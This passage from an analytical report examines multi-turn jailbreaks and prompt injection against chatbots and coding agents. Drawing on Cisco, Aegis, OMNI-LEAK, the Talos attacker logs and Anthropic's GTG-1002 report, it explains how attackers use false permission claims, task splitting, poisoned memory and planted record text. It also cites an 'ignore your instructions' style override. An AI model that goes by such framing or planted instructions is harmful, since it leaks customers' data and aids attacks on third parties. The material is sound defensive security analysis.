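where p is the success rate and n is the number of independent attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of 11.16% on about 466 attacks. If every attack was independent, the margin is 2.9 points either way, which gives a range of 8.3% to 14.0%.

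The attacks probably weren't independent, because each conversation contained about 4.8 of them on average. If one attack succeeds, another in the same conversation may well be more likely to succeed. In the extreme case, all the attacks in a conversation succeed or fail together, so the study has only about 97 independent observations of Opus 4.5. The margin of error is then 6.3 points, and the range widens to between 4.9% and 17.4%.

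The truth probably lies somewhere between these two cases. A standard correction multiplies the simple margin by

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of attacks per conversation and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes, from 0 for independent attacks to 1 for attacks that always share a result. A correlation of 0.3 would give Opus 4.5 a margin of about 4.2 points. The totals alone do not reveal the real correlation. Conley and Chang used the simple formula and acknowledge that it may understate the uncertainty.

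The wider range for Opus 4.5 includes the measured rates of the eight least vulnerable models, from Nova 2 Lite at 7.89% to Claude Opus 4.6 at 16.20%, so it is unclear which of them is the most resistant. The bigger differences are reliable. Even with only 97 independent observations, GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate would be at least 16%, far above its single-turn rate. The reduction for Grok with reasoning on is also much too large to be due to chance.

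A separate problem is that the 2026 rates count attacks rather than conversations, so a deployer cannot tell from them how many conversations would end in at least one breach. Opus 4.5's rate corresponds to about 52 successful attacks, which could have occurred in as few as about 11 of the 97 conversations or as many as 52. The 2025 average of 64% counts whole conversations, so it is not on the same scale as the 2026 rates.

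### What Cisco's tests leave out

Both studies tested base models without a deployer's guardrails, but cloud providers' own filters may still have been active. Cisco said in a note on its public leaderboard of model security that some providers have built-in filters that testers cannot switch off. If these filters also affected the May tests, some of the measured resistance came from them and not from the model.

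Cisco's researchers also favoured prompts that had a high success rate, especially for sensitive subjects such as violence and self-harm. The percentages therefore do not estimate how often ordinary users get harmful answers, or how often real attackers succeed. Less effective prompts would presumably have produced lower rates for the same models.

For the May report, Conley and Chang used the success labels already in Cisco's data, without judging the outcomes again or assessing how reliable the labels were. Labelling errors could shift all the rates up or down, or affect some models more than others, and the margins of error above do not account for them.

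Cisco says the findings are meant to inform capabilities like those in AI Defense, a product it sells to protect AI systems. In November, Cisco (2026) announced that it was adding Anthropic's Claude Mythos to AI Defense as a red-teaming tool. The company now has a business relationship with one of the developers it ranks, though it announced this more than five months after the May study. Its commercial interest is a reason to look for independent confirmation, but some of the results do little to help it sell AI Defense. For example, the Nova models performed better over several turns, and a setting that customers can enable themselves produced a large improvement.

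In the academic benchmark by Song and colleagues, the advantage of multi-turn attacks over single-message attacks grew with the number of turns, although differences in wording could explain part of it.

Conley and Chang also cite a 2025 study by Singhania and colleagues, *Multi-lingual multi-turn automated red teaming for LLMs*, which found models 71% more vulnerable after five turns than after one. This is a relative increase, so a success rate of 10% would rise to about 17%. The effect is in the same direction as in Cisco's studies but far smaller than the ninefold rise for GPT-5.4.

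### The biological-weapons headline

In July 2026, news outlets repeated a Wall Street Journal report that Cisco's researchers had obtained information on biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering conversations around the models' restrictions. The headline of The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* also gave attack success rates as high as 88%. Readers could easily take this to mean that 88% of attempts to get biological-weapons information had worked.

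The 88% is almost certainly the May study's figure for all kinds of harm. The Next Web's article gives a range of 8% to 88% for 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. The May study also tested 15 models from these five developers, with a range of 7.89% to 88.30%. Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off had the highest figure, but it is not one of the three chatbots in the biological-weapons story. Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, which also relied on the Journal, gives no success rate.

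The May data would have been little use for calculating such a rate anyway. Most categories of harm had only five attacks per model, so one more success would move a model's rate in that category by 20 percentage points. Even with all 15 models pooled, success rates ranged from 3.7% for bomb threats to 61.3% for murder, so an overall rate is a poor guide to any one category.

The press accounts do support the narrower claim that Cisco got potentially dangerous answers from all three chatbots. They do not show how often this happened or whether the answers would have helped anyone make a weapon. Biology and terrorism experts judged some of ChatGPT's answers "dangerously accurate", but those answers came from other users' conversations, not Cisco's tests. The accounts also refer to the chatbots by product name, so it is unclear whether Cisco got past the finished products' guardrails or only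 the underlying models' refusals.

### Results for newer models

Developers have since replaced many of the models in the May study, and results for the successors are harder to find. Wei and colleagues report one of the few multi-turn figures, a 46.5% success rate against Gemini 3.8 Flash. This is lower than Cisco's 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro, but the two tests differed too much to show whether Google's models improved.

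Cisco adds models to its leaderboard as developers release them, but in a July 2026 interview with the Japanese outlet @IT, Amy Chang still used Claude Opus 4.5 as an example. The resulting article, *AIは何度も話しかけると“落ちる” ガードレール突破検証で分かった最も安全なLLM* (田渕, 2026), reports that Opus 4.5 resisted 88.8% of multi-turn attacks, which matches the May result. It also appears to say that Gemini resisted 73.3%. In the May report, 73.3% of attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, so it resisted only about 27%.

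The leaderboard's overall score gives equal weight to single-turn and multi-turn resistance, so a strong result in one can hide a weak result in the other. On the May figures, GPT-5.4 would score about 86%, in the band Cisco labels "Excellent", even though nearly a quarter of multi-turn attacks on it succeeded.

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, tested four newer models. It combined more than 60 publicly known jailbreak techniques into 1,500 attacks on each model, covering chemical, biological, cyber and other serious threats. It called a jailbreak "universal" if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one of those areas. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one cost about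 $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. FAR.AI spent more than $14,200 on the other two models without finding any.

Grok and Gemini models also had the highest multi-turn attack success rates in Cisco's May study. Two organisations using different methods therefore found the same developers' models easiest to attack, which makes Cisco's broad ordering more credible. But FAR.AI tested jailbreaks in general, not multi-turn attacks specifically. It also defined success strictly. An attack that worked on half of all requests in one area would not have counted, so a result of zero does not mean that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused everything.

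Gray Swan, an AI safety company, published results for still newer models in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure, but gives no rate. In tests of prompt injection, where instructions are hidden in material that a model processes, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant model and failed within 15 attacks in 2.3% of cases. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL failed in 94.3%. Hidden instructions are a different threat from a user who steers a conversation, so Gemini 4 Argon's low rate does not show that Google has fixed the multi-turn weakness that Cisco measured in Gemini 3 Pro.

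## What can an attacker gain from a company's chatbot?

An attacker's gains depend mostly on what the company has connected to its chatbot. If the chatbot only writes text, the attacker can get unsuitable or false replies, free use of a language model and perhaps the system prompt. If it can also look up records or use tools, the attacker may obtain other customers' data, or get the company to send an email or reset a password. Access controls outside the model can prevent many of these more serious harms, however persuasive the attacker is. They are much less effective against off-topic use, offensive replies and false promises, so a defence that reads the conversation can help more with those.

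### Assets and attackers

A threat model sets out what needs protection, who might attack it and how they could reach it. For a company with a customer chatbot, the things to protect usually include customer data, the system prompt, any connected tools, the company's reputation and its legal position.

The red-teaming framework in *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) divides the data further. Its test conversations escalate towards the system prompt, passwords and access keys, software settings, personal information, internal configuration, and documents that the chatbot has retrieved. Other tests target another user's orders or, on a service shared by several companies, another company's data. The framework counts a leak only when the reply contains a real secret, which is sensible because a language model can easily invent a plausible password.

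Attackers differ in what they can write and what they want.

| Attacker | What they can write | What they might want |
|---|---|---|
| Curious customer | Messages in their own chat | Amusement, or a screenshot to share |
| Fraudster | Messages in their own chat, sometimes using a victim's stolen details | Money, account access or personal data |
| Competitor | Messages in a chat opened as a customer | Pricing rules, the system prompt or internal documents |
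| Outsider who plants text | Text in an email, document or record that the chatbot later reads | Data or actions available to whoever is using the chatbot |

Customers, fraudsters and competitors can all carry out multi-turn attacks because they receive the chatbot's replies. An outsider who plants text for the chatbot to read usually receives no replies and has to prepare the whole attack in advance.

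Text from all these people ends up in the same context as the deployer's instructions, and models cannot reliably tell the two apart. A company's internal database may also contain untrusted text if outsiders can add to it. A bank's transaction records, for example, include payment references typed by whoever sent the money.

Singh's 2024 article for the Cloud Security Alliance outlines four scenarios: a support chatbot reveals its system prompt, a financial chatbot discloses account details and transaction history, a healthcare chatbot drifts into unrelated or harmful subjects, and a social media chatbot produces toxic content. The article reports no incidents, so it is not evidence that any of these happens often. Each scenario also depends on facts about the system that the article leaves out.

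### A bank's support assistant in three designs

In the financial scenario, an attacker gets information useful for identity theft by asking a series of small questions. Whether this can happen depends on how the chatbot gets its data. Suppose a bank is choosing between three designs for a support assistant.

In a text-only design, the assistant answers questions from the bank's public help pages and cannot look up accounts. An attacker could spend an hour building up a false story and still not obtain anyone's balance, because no balance enters the model's context. The model might make one up, but that would not expose a real customer. Customer details could still leak if the bank put them in the system prompt or the help documents, or trained the model on old support conversations.

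In an own-records design, the customer signs in first. When the model requests account data, the bank's software takes the customer's identity from the login and returns only that person's records. The model can't change that identity, so a customer who persuades it to ignore every rule in its system prompt still gets only their own records. A fraudster with a stolen login could read the victim's records, but could do the same on the bank's website.

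In an all-records design, the assistant can look up any account, and the system prompt tells the model to give details only to the account holder. The model therefore decides who may see which records, and the attacker writes much of the text it relies on. A convincing lie could lead it to retrieve and display a stranger's records. Having several turns may help the attacker, who can establish a false identity before asking for anything sensitive.

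Persuasion alone therefore exposes other customers' data only in the all-records design. The bank can fix this by having its software check every lookup against the login, which turns the assistant into the own-records version. If employees who need access to many accounts also use the assistant, the software can apply each employee's existing permissions. A conversation-aware defence might make the all-records design harder to exploit, but an attacker who succeeds once in a hundred attempts still gets someone's records.

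*Aegis* (Li, Chen and Wei, 2026) tested something close to this comparison. The study simulated voice agents for a bank call centre, an IT help desk and a logistics company, using seven models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family. GPT-4o, one of the seven, also played the attacker, adapting to the agent's replies over up to ten turns. In one version, the agent could read raw records and check a caller's answers against them, while in the other it could only send queries through an intermediate software layer. The ranges below cover the seven models.

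| Type of attack | Agent reads raw records | Agent can only send queries |
|---|---|---|
| Getting past identity checks | 9.2–18.0% | 0% |
| Obtaining private data | 13.6–27.8% | 0% |
| Gaining extra privileges | 6.4–27.8% | 3.2–14.8% |
| Planting false instructions in the history or records | 3.6–18.8% | 7.2–15.2% |
| Wasting resources, including off-task requests | 36.8–71.8% | 44.8–71.2% |

Between about one in seven and one in four attempts to obtain private data succeeded when the agent had raw access, and none did when it had query-only access. Li, Chen and Wei describe 50 attempts per model for each type of attack, and zero successes in 50 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%. The sample size is uncertain, because a reported rate such as 10.4% cannot come from exactly 50 attempts. But there is good reason to expect a rate near zero with query-only access, because the agent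 never had the raw records to reveal.

Query-only access did little to stop the other attacks. Planted instructions succeeded more often against five of the seven models, and off-task requests stayed common. Even the lower rates for gaining privileges would worry a bank, since the examples include higher credit limits and transfers above the daily cap. However, GPT-4o also judged the results, mainly by whether the agent complied. An agent might agree to raise a credit limit without raising it, and a real bank's software might block the change.

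The all-records design can also fail without a long conversation. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes a simulated telephone company whose agent could look up customers by number. The attacker falsely claimed to be a staff member with a legitimate reason for the request. The agent retrieved the customer's record and disclosed their name, email address, phone number and home address. The attacker only had to send text to the agent and needed no other access to the company's systems. A guardrail that read the earlier turns would have gained little extra information, but a check on the requester's login would have stopped the lookup.

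### Does a system prompt need to stay secret?

Any chatbot with a system prompt could in principle leak it. The harm depends on what the deployer wrote in it. If the prompt only sets the tone and lists permitted subjects, an attacker learns little of value, although knowing the exact rules may help them plan another attack. A competitor might learn more from a prompt that contains unpublished discounts. If the prompt contains a password, anyone who obtains it may be able to enter another system without using the chatbot.

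*Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products* reports manual attacks on 17 consumer products by Unit 42, a research team at Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products. The results date from 10 November 2024, and developers have since updated or replaced the products' models. The study is useful mainly because the researchers attacked finished products instead of bare models, and tried to extract data as well as harmful content.

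Multi-turn attacks obtained harmful content between 39.5% and 54.6% of the time, depending on the category, compared with 20.7% to 28.3% for single messages. Single messages were better at obtaining system prompts, succeeding 1.6% of the time, compared with 0.24%, or about two out of 850 attempts, for multi-turn attacks. One simple type of single message, telling the model to disregard its instructions, obtained system prompts 9.9% of the time. Neither multi-turn method obtained any training data or personal data.

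The gap for harmful content is weaker evidence for the effect of multiple turns than it seems, because Unit 42 tried six single-message methods, including some that hardly worked, but only the two multi-turn methods it had found most effective. Its best single-message method, which hides the request in a story, succeeded between 52.1% and 73.9% of the time, more often than either multi-turn method. The zero for personal data has no bearing on a bank assistant that can look up accounts, because the products tested were general consumer ones without access to a company's customer records.

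In 2026, Conley and Chang reported that 31 of 75 multi-turn attempts at prompt extraction succeeded across 15 models. That is a rate of 41.33%, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way by the simple formula. The rate is higher than Unit 42's by far more than chance would explain, but this does not show that prompts became easier to steal. Because Cisco favoured effective attacks and tested models without a deployer's system prompt, it is unclear what a successful extraction would have given an attacker against a real product.

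Neither figure is a good estimate for a particular company's chatbot, but a company doesn't need an estimate if it assumes that its prompt will leak. The makers of The Librarian, an AI assistant that manages email, calendars and documents, took this view after a researcher found ways to obtain its system prompt. They told CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, that prompt content "is not a secrecy boundary in our threat model".

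This position is reasonable if the prompt contains no credentials and no access rule depends on its secrecy. It also avoids the difficult problem of detecting leaks. For example, a user could get The Librarian's prompt by asking the assistant to put it in a generated image or add it to an uploaded document. A guardrail that checked only the assistant's text replies could have missed both.

### Why use a company's chatbot for harmful text?

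Anyone who wants offensive jokes or dangerous advice can try a public chatbot or run an open-weight model. A company's chatbot usually runs on the same kind of model, so it is unlikely to provide harmful information that an attacker could not get elsewhere. The attacker does get free use, possibly less supervision, and replies that appear under the company's name.

The company pays when an attacker uses its chatbot for free. Brejlová, in *Váš firemní chatbot může pracovat pro hackery*, reports a demonstration in Prague by Chema Alonso, a Spanish security researcher who is now a vice-president at Cloudflare. An online comics shop's chatbot refused his plain request for programming help, but wrote the code after he connected the request to choosing a comic. He then showed how someone could put a programming interface in front of such a chatbot and offer other people access to it. He used the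 interface to get a biscuit recipe, a short science-fiction story and more code from the model the shop was paying for.

Alonso said that the trick often works but depends on the model and the wording. The off-task rates in the *Aegis* tests suggest that the weakness is common, at least among older models. The minimum conditions are also easy to meet: the model can write about more than the company's business, and nothing outside the model stops it. Limiting the number of messages or the length of replies would reduce the cost, even if the company never checked what users wrote.

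It is harder to establish whether a company's chatbot is less closely watched. A shop's chat window may not require an account, so the shop has fewer ways to recognise or exclude someone. The model's provider receives every request through the shop's application and may not know which visitor wrote it. But a shop's chatbot has a narrower range of normal uses than a general one. Requests for computer programs are ordinary on a public chatbot, but a comics shop could easily find them if it looked.

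In Singh's healthcare scenario, the chatbot drifts from medical questions to unrelated or harmful subjects and gives misinformation. If an attacker caused the drift deliberately, only the attacker reads the misinformation at first. The danger is greater for a patient who accidentally wanders off topic and believes the answer. A defence that detects the change of subject could protect that patient, so its value to the company does not depend entirely on how many users are hostile.

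Toxic output does little damage unless many people see it. A chatbot that posts on a social network can offend many people as soon as it replies. In a private support chat, the attacker has to publish the exchange, usually as a screenshot, and can leave out the messages that led to the toxic reply. If the company has kept the whole conversation, it can show what the screenshot left out, but many people will already have seen the screenshot.

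A chatbot's reply can spread widely even when nobody is attacking. In April 2025, a support bot at Cursor, which makes programming software, told a developer that each subscription was now limited to one device, a policy the bot had made up. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), the claim circulated on Hacker News and Reddit before a co-founder corrected it. The following month, Lloyd's of London launched insurance for claims against companies whose AI products perform badly.

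### Who is responsible for what a chatbot writes?

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's mistake. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt read in the chatbot's reply that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Air Canada's actual policy excluded applications after travel, and the airline refused a refund. The reply had included a link to the page with the correct rule.

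Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees.

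Under the test set by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, Moffatt, an honest customer who had asked an ordinary question, had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that the statement was wrong or misleading, that the airline had been negligent, and that relying on the statement was reasonable and caused a loss. This test is stricter than PYMNTS's reading of the decision, which is that companies are liable for whatever their AI systems state on their behalf.

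Someone who spends ten messages manoeuvring a chatbot into promising a free flight would have trouble showing that they reasonably relied on the promise. But the airline would probably need the whole conversation to prove what happened, since a screenshot of the promise alone could look much like Moffatt's. Conversation records are therefore useful in a dispute even if no automated defence uses them.

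Reliance may be less of an obstacle when a chatbot makes false claims about someone outside the conversation. On 9 June 2026, the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the summaries had linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps, although none of the cited sources did so. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. The court rejected this argument and treated the summaries as Google's own statements.

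The Munich case concerned a search feature that showed false claims to ordinary users. If an attacker instead coaxed a shop's chatbot into defaming a rival and then published the result, the attacker would have done much to create and spread the claim. Neither ruling settles how a court would divide the blame in that situation, but both reject the argument that a company escapes responsibility because a reader could have found the truth elsewhere.

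### How text becomes action

A language model needs tools connected by its deployer to take actions such as sending an email. To use a tool, the model writes a request that names the tool and supplies details such as the recipient and message. The application carries out the request using its own permissions, then adds the result to the model's context. An attacker who can influence what the model writes may therefore be able to use permissions that they do not have themselves. Security specialists call a program in this position a "confused deputy".

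Many support chatbots can email customers a transcript of their conversation. Inti De Ceukelaire, of the security company Intigriti, found that some did not properly check who was asking, and got a chatbot to write and send what amounted to a phishing email from the company's own address. Without the email feature, only the person who had asked for the text would have seen it. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, reports that De Ceukelaire earned more than $50,000 in rewards for flaws he found in customer-service chatbots over a few weekends.

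Attackers caused far more damage through Meta's support chatbot for Instagram, which helped people locked out of their accounts. From about 17 April 2026 until Meta discovered the problem on 31 May, attackers got the system to send password-reset links to email addresses that did not belong to the account holders. Meta put the number of affected accounts at 20,225. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* (2026) notes that Meta considers this an upper limit, because some requests may have come from the real owners. The attackers could have seen private messages, contact details and dates of birth.

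Reports differ on the cause. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* calls the attack a prompt injection and says it bypassed two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, reports that the affected accounts did not have two-factor authentication. In a letter quoted in TechRadar's *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen* (2026), Meta wrote that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed separate code that failed to check the email address against the one on the account.

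Meta had an interest in defending its AI tool, but its explanation fits the attack, which was simple and did not require wearing down a model that kept refusing. A genuine customer who had lost access to an old email account might have made a similar request, so even a full transcript might not have looked suspicious. Checking the address in code would have blocked the reset whatever the attackers told the chatbot.

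The flaws in The Librarian exposed more of the company's own systems. One of its tools fetched web pages, and a signed-in user could direct it to internal addresses that an outsider could not normally reach. According to CERT/CC, this exposed a list of running processes and the login page for an internal database tool, and could have let an attacker steal credentials. The company has fixed the flaws. It needed to restrict which addresses the tool could reach, because a guardrail that looked only for harmful language would not have blocked a request for a web page.

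A chatbot that retrieves documents can act on instructions an attacker has planted in them. *OMNI-LEAK* (2026) tests this with a model that passes questions to a second model connected to an employee database. An attacker plants instructions in the database, and later a user asks a harmless question about a colleague. The second model reads the planted text while looking for the answer and can be led to retrieve social security numbers from a private table. The attacker never sends either model a message and, in some versions of the attack, does not know how the database is organised.

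This kind of attack also limits the protection the bank gets from letting its assistant retrieve only the current customer's records. An outsider could send a customer a small payment with instructions in the reference field, which the assistant might read when the customer asks about recent transactions. If the assistant could also send email to any address, it might send that customer's records to the outsider. The bank could prevent this by allowing email only to the customer's address on file.

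Stored memory can extend the effects of an attack beyond one conversation. If a chatbot saves notes about a customer and adds them to later conversations, a false instruction in the notes may influence replies weeks later. Li, Chen and Wei describe a banking version in which an attacker places an unauthorised transaction instruction in earlier dialogue, and the agent later treats it as valid. A monitor that reads only the current conversation would miss the exchange where the instruction first appeared. The bank would need to record where each note came from, and its software could still require the customer to confirm any transfer in the banking app.

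## Do real attackers use these methods?

Real attackers do use these methods, although the known cases are mostly cruder than the attacks researchers test. Criminals and at least one group that Anthropic believes was state-sponsored have split harmful work into innocuous parts, often spread over several sessions. They also claimed to have permission for the work, which the models usually could not check. A defence that reads only one conversation at a time therefore addresses only part of what these attackers did.

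Evidence about attackers comes from researchers' demonstrations, AI providers' reports of misuse, and records that attackers left behind. A demonstration can show that a method works, but not that attackers use it. In 2023, for example, the biologist Kevin Esvelt asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a pathogen that could cause mass death and received accurate instructions, according to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). Esvelt was trying to warn people about the risk. Cisco's laboratory tests also can't show whether attackers use these methods. Providers' reports describe real misuse, but each company chooses what to publish. Recovered records are the most direct evidence of what attackers type, but they cover only attackers careless enough to leave them where researchers can find them.

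Cisco's researchers justified their tests by claiming that "Real adversaries iterate", in a passage reposted on longform.social. They attributed four of the five strategies they tested to real attackers, leaving out misdirection. Recovered records make it possible to check some of this.

### Prompt logs from attackers' machines

Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini can leave a log of prompts on the user's computer. *Keep going bro you've got this*, published on 4 August 2026 by Cisco's threat intelligence group, Talos, analyses a collection of these logs and related files. Hackers had accidentally exposed the material online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

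Talos describes the collection as "significant" but doesn't say how many logs it contains or how many people produced them. It reports session counts for only a few cases: five from the operator of a bulk-mail system, 64 from a security tester who wrote in Brazilian Portuguese, and two unusually long ones from a Chinese speaker. Other cases involved Spanish and Turkish speakers, a probable Russian speaker and someone who apparently spoke French. Their skills ranged from novice to advanced. For the French speaker, the researchers recovered instruction files and tools but no conversation.

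Most of these people got models to comply, and Cisco Talos found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks in their attempts. Often the user simply claimed to own the equipment under attack. Others said the work was for a capture-the-flag contest, in which hackers compete to attack purpose-built targets, or a bug bounty programme, in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws. Some split risky work across several sessions and files. Mascellino's (2026) headline, *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*, emphasises the splitting, but the original analysis gives at least as much weight to unsupported claims of permission.

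One fraud operator saved the claim in the assistant's persistent memory, with a note that all targets were "pre-approved". Every later session began with that note in the context, so the operator never had to argue the point again. A guardrail that checks only the newest message would miss this.

The clearest example of splitting is Hephaestus, a toolkit that ran break-ins without human supervision. Its operators divided the work among more than a dozen AI agents and 15 written procedures. They gave no agent the full objective and preferred neutral wording. Cisco Talos found that the operators compromised a series of targets, mainly in Southeast Asia, and found little or no sign that the models had objected.

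The logs therefore support much of what Cisco's laboratory researchers wrote about real attackers. The Brazilian case resembles gradual escalation. The user began with a demonstration of a weakness in a login system, then asked for a version that would find working passwords, then expanded the search. The assistant's tool tried about 1.9 million passwords without success. The escalation may not have been a tactic, though, because programming work normally proceeds from a small test to a larger one.

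All these cases involve assistants and agents that write code or run commands, so we can infer little from them about how often people attack a shop's or a bank's customer chatbot. The Chinese speaker wanted to underpay for hosted AI models, but looked for flaws in the software that handled access and billing instead of talking a company's chatbot into doing free work.

### Divided tasks in the GTG-1002 campaign

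In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that used its coding assistant, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations. It attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002, and confirmed a handful of break-ins. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) explains how the operators got around Claude's training to refuse such work.

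The operators claimed to work for legitimate cyber security firms and to be using Claude for defensive testing. Anthropic calls this role-play "the key" to getting Claude to take part. The operators also built software that broke each attack into technical tasks and assigned them to different instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate in isolation. The software tracked the whole attack, combined results from several sessions and chose the next request based on what Claude had found.

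This closely matches the category in Li and colleagues' survey for tasks divided among isolated sessions. A monitor that read only one session would have found a technical job and perhaps a plausible explanation for it. However, Claude also wrote files recording each attack's progress and kept its working context across sessions lasting several days. A monitor with access to those files and that context could therefore have found some evidence of the wider campaign.

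The false story worked for long enough to let the operators launch the campaign. Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection, and it then spent ten days working out the extent of the attack and banning accounts. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, at several per second. Such a pattern can reveal an attacker even when each request is acceptable, but an attacker could avoid it by working more slowly.

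Google identified a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts designed to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which Google normally summarises before showing it to users. Its investigators inferred from the breadth of the questions that someone was trying to copy Gemini's reasoning ability in other languages. No single prompt could have supported that inference, although Google's systems recognised the attack in real time.

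Anthropic did not include the conversations in its report, so outsiders cannot judge how convincing the false story was or whether Claude ever objected to it. The report also recommends that security teams try AI for cyber defence, a use for which Anthropic sells Claude. But the report describes how criminals and spies misused Anthropic's own product, which is unflattering to the company, and the recovered logs independently show other attackers using the same two methods.

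### Users who asked ChatGPT about poisons

In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. According to Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, OpenAI told the newspaper that most questions were about poisons. Accounts of the Journal's findings disagree about when this happened. Pearl says the questions were asked in the summer of 2025, while The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* says they came in from that summer onwards. The Romanian article *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș* dates the conversations behind the investigation to early 2026.

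Experts in biology and terrorism later read the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". The Journal got this verdict second-hand, from people familiar with the matter, and the accounts do not include how many answers the experts judged this way. Some instructions were reportedly simple enough for a high-school biology student to follow. Following instructions on paper is much easier than making a weapon, and Pearl thinks reliable books are probably still more dangerous than chatbots.

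It is unclear whether these users had to manipulate ChatGPT. Pearl describes no trick. The headline of Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026) says that users fooled the chatbots, but the only trick in the article is an old one, in which someone framed a request for a napalm recipe as a bedtime story. Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions* uses the same example and adds that the chatbot had refused at first. Neither article connects the story to the users who asked about poisons. DonanımHaber's *Wall Street Journal* does say that users could get past the limits by rephrasing a question or making it more theoretical, but not how many needed to.

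Some users probably just asked and got an answer. The Decoder reports that executives had told staff the models should not refuse too often, because refusals could obstruct health researchers, and this may be why the models answered. If so, the main failure was in OpenAI's choice of which requests to refuse. A check on the single message could have caught a plain request for a poison recipe, and reading the earlier turns would have added little.

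One case does support considering the whole conversation. A user asked how to make ricin, a deadly poison, received detailed guidance, and then reportedly expressed a wish to kill their parents. The threat came too late to affect the first answer. But having the instructions made the threat far more urgent, and a reviewer who read only the threat would not know the user had them.

*ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș* notes that people put similar questions to Claude, Gemini and Grok, and that the Journal could not establish whether the users wanted to make weapons or were testing the chatbots' limits.

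### What a transcript can settle

Several of the recovered logs contain false claims that a careful reader of the conversation could have doubted. The bulk-mail operator asked whether it was legal to mail millions of people. The model first called the plan "phishing-adjacent" because the recipients had never signed up to the service named in the messages. When the operator said that they were all former users of his site, the model accepted this and suggested an innocent explanation for mailing-list names that pointed to other companies. According to Cisco Talos, the operator had described the lists as separate outside audiences.

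A second model that read the transcript but had no task to complete for the operator might well have noticed the contradiction. It would not have known that people complained online between 2009 and 2011 that the same site collected contacts without consent. The researchers found those complaints by looking outside the logs.

Another user claimed to be testing a home network's protection against denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a target with traffic. The model wrote the tool. The user then mentioned nearly 2,000 Android televisions that were apparently already under their control. The model objected repeatedly, but it had already supplied the basic functions. The conversation history would have justified stopping the later help with repairs and suspending the account, but it could not have exposed the lie before the user wrote the messages that revealed it.

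Often nothing in the conversation contradicts the claim. Someone who says "my own server" may be telling the truth, and honest security testers use the same assistants for the same jobs. Cisco Talos describes an apparently legitimate researcher whose instruction file listed permitted targets, forbidden targets and the payment for each type of flaw, but an attacker could write a similar file. Talos's researchers often could not tell whether a user was working for a client or had invented one to get the model's help.

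Some models sensibly asked for proof. One refused to test a company's systems until the user supplied a link to a bug bounty programme or a written agreement. But models applied this standard inconsistently. In the Brazilian user's sessions, the assistant demanded written authorisation for one exploit but accepted a short claim of ownership before other attacks. Users could also forge any document they paste into the chat. To verify their claims, a provider would have to check something they cannot simply type, such as by requesting a change to the website that only its owner could make.

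Companies with customer chatbots often have an easier job because they can check who a user claims to be against the login, as the bank in the earlier example could. A conversation-aware defence is more useful for claims they can't check against a record, such as why the user is asking a question.

Even a successful refusal may only send an attacker elsewhere. A Spanish speaker looking for flaws in apps on the messaging service Telegram spent a long time trying to persuade a model that kept refusing. The attacker then switched to an "uncensored" model, which completed the work. The defence worked for the first model's provider, but at most it gave the app owners some extra time. A company protecting its own customer data gains more from a refusal, because an attacker cannot get that data by switching to another model.

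### How much misuse goes unrecorded?

AI providers can see only what happens on their own services. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how Claude is used, although it thinks attackers probably use other leading models in similar ways. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no record with any provider. Monitoring across sessions can also miss an attack if the attacker sends each part of the task to a different company.

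The attackers we know about were conspicuous or careless. GTG-1002 attracted attention through sustained activity, and the people in the Talos logs left files exposed. The absence of elaborate techniques from the logs shows that many attackers didn't need them, but it is weak evidence that nobody uses them, because more careful attackers may use subtler methods.

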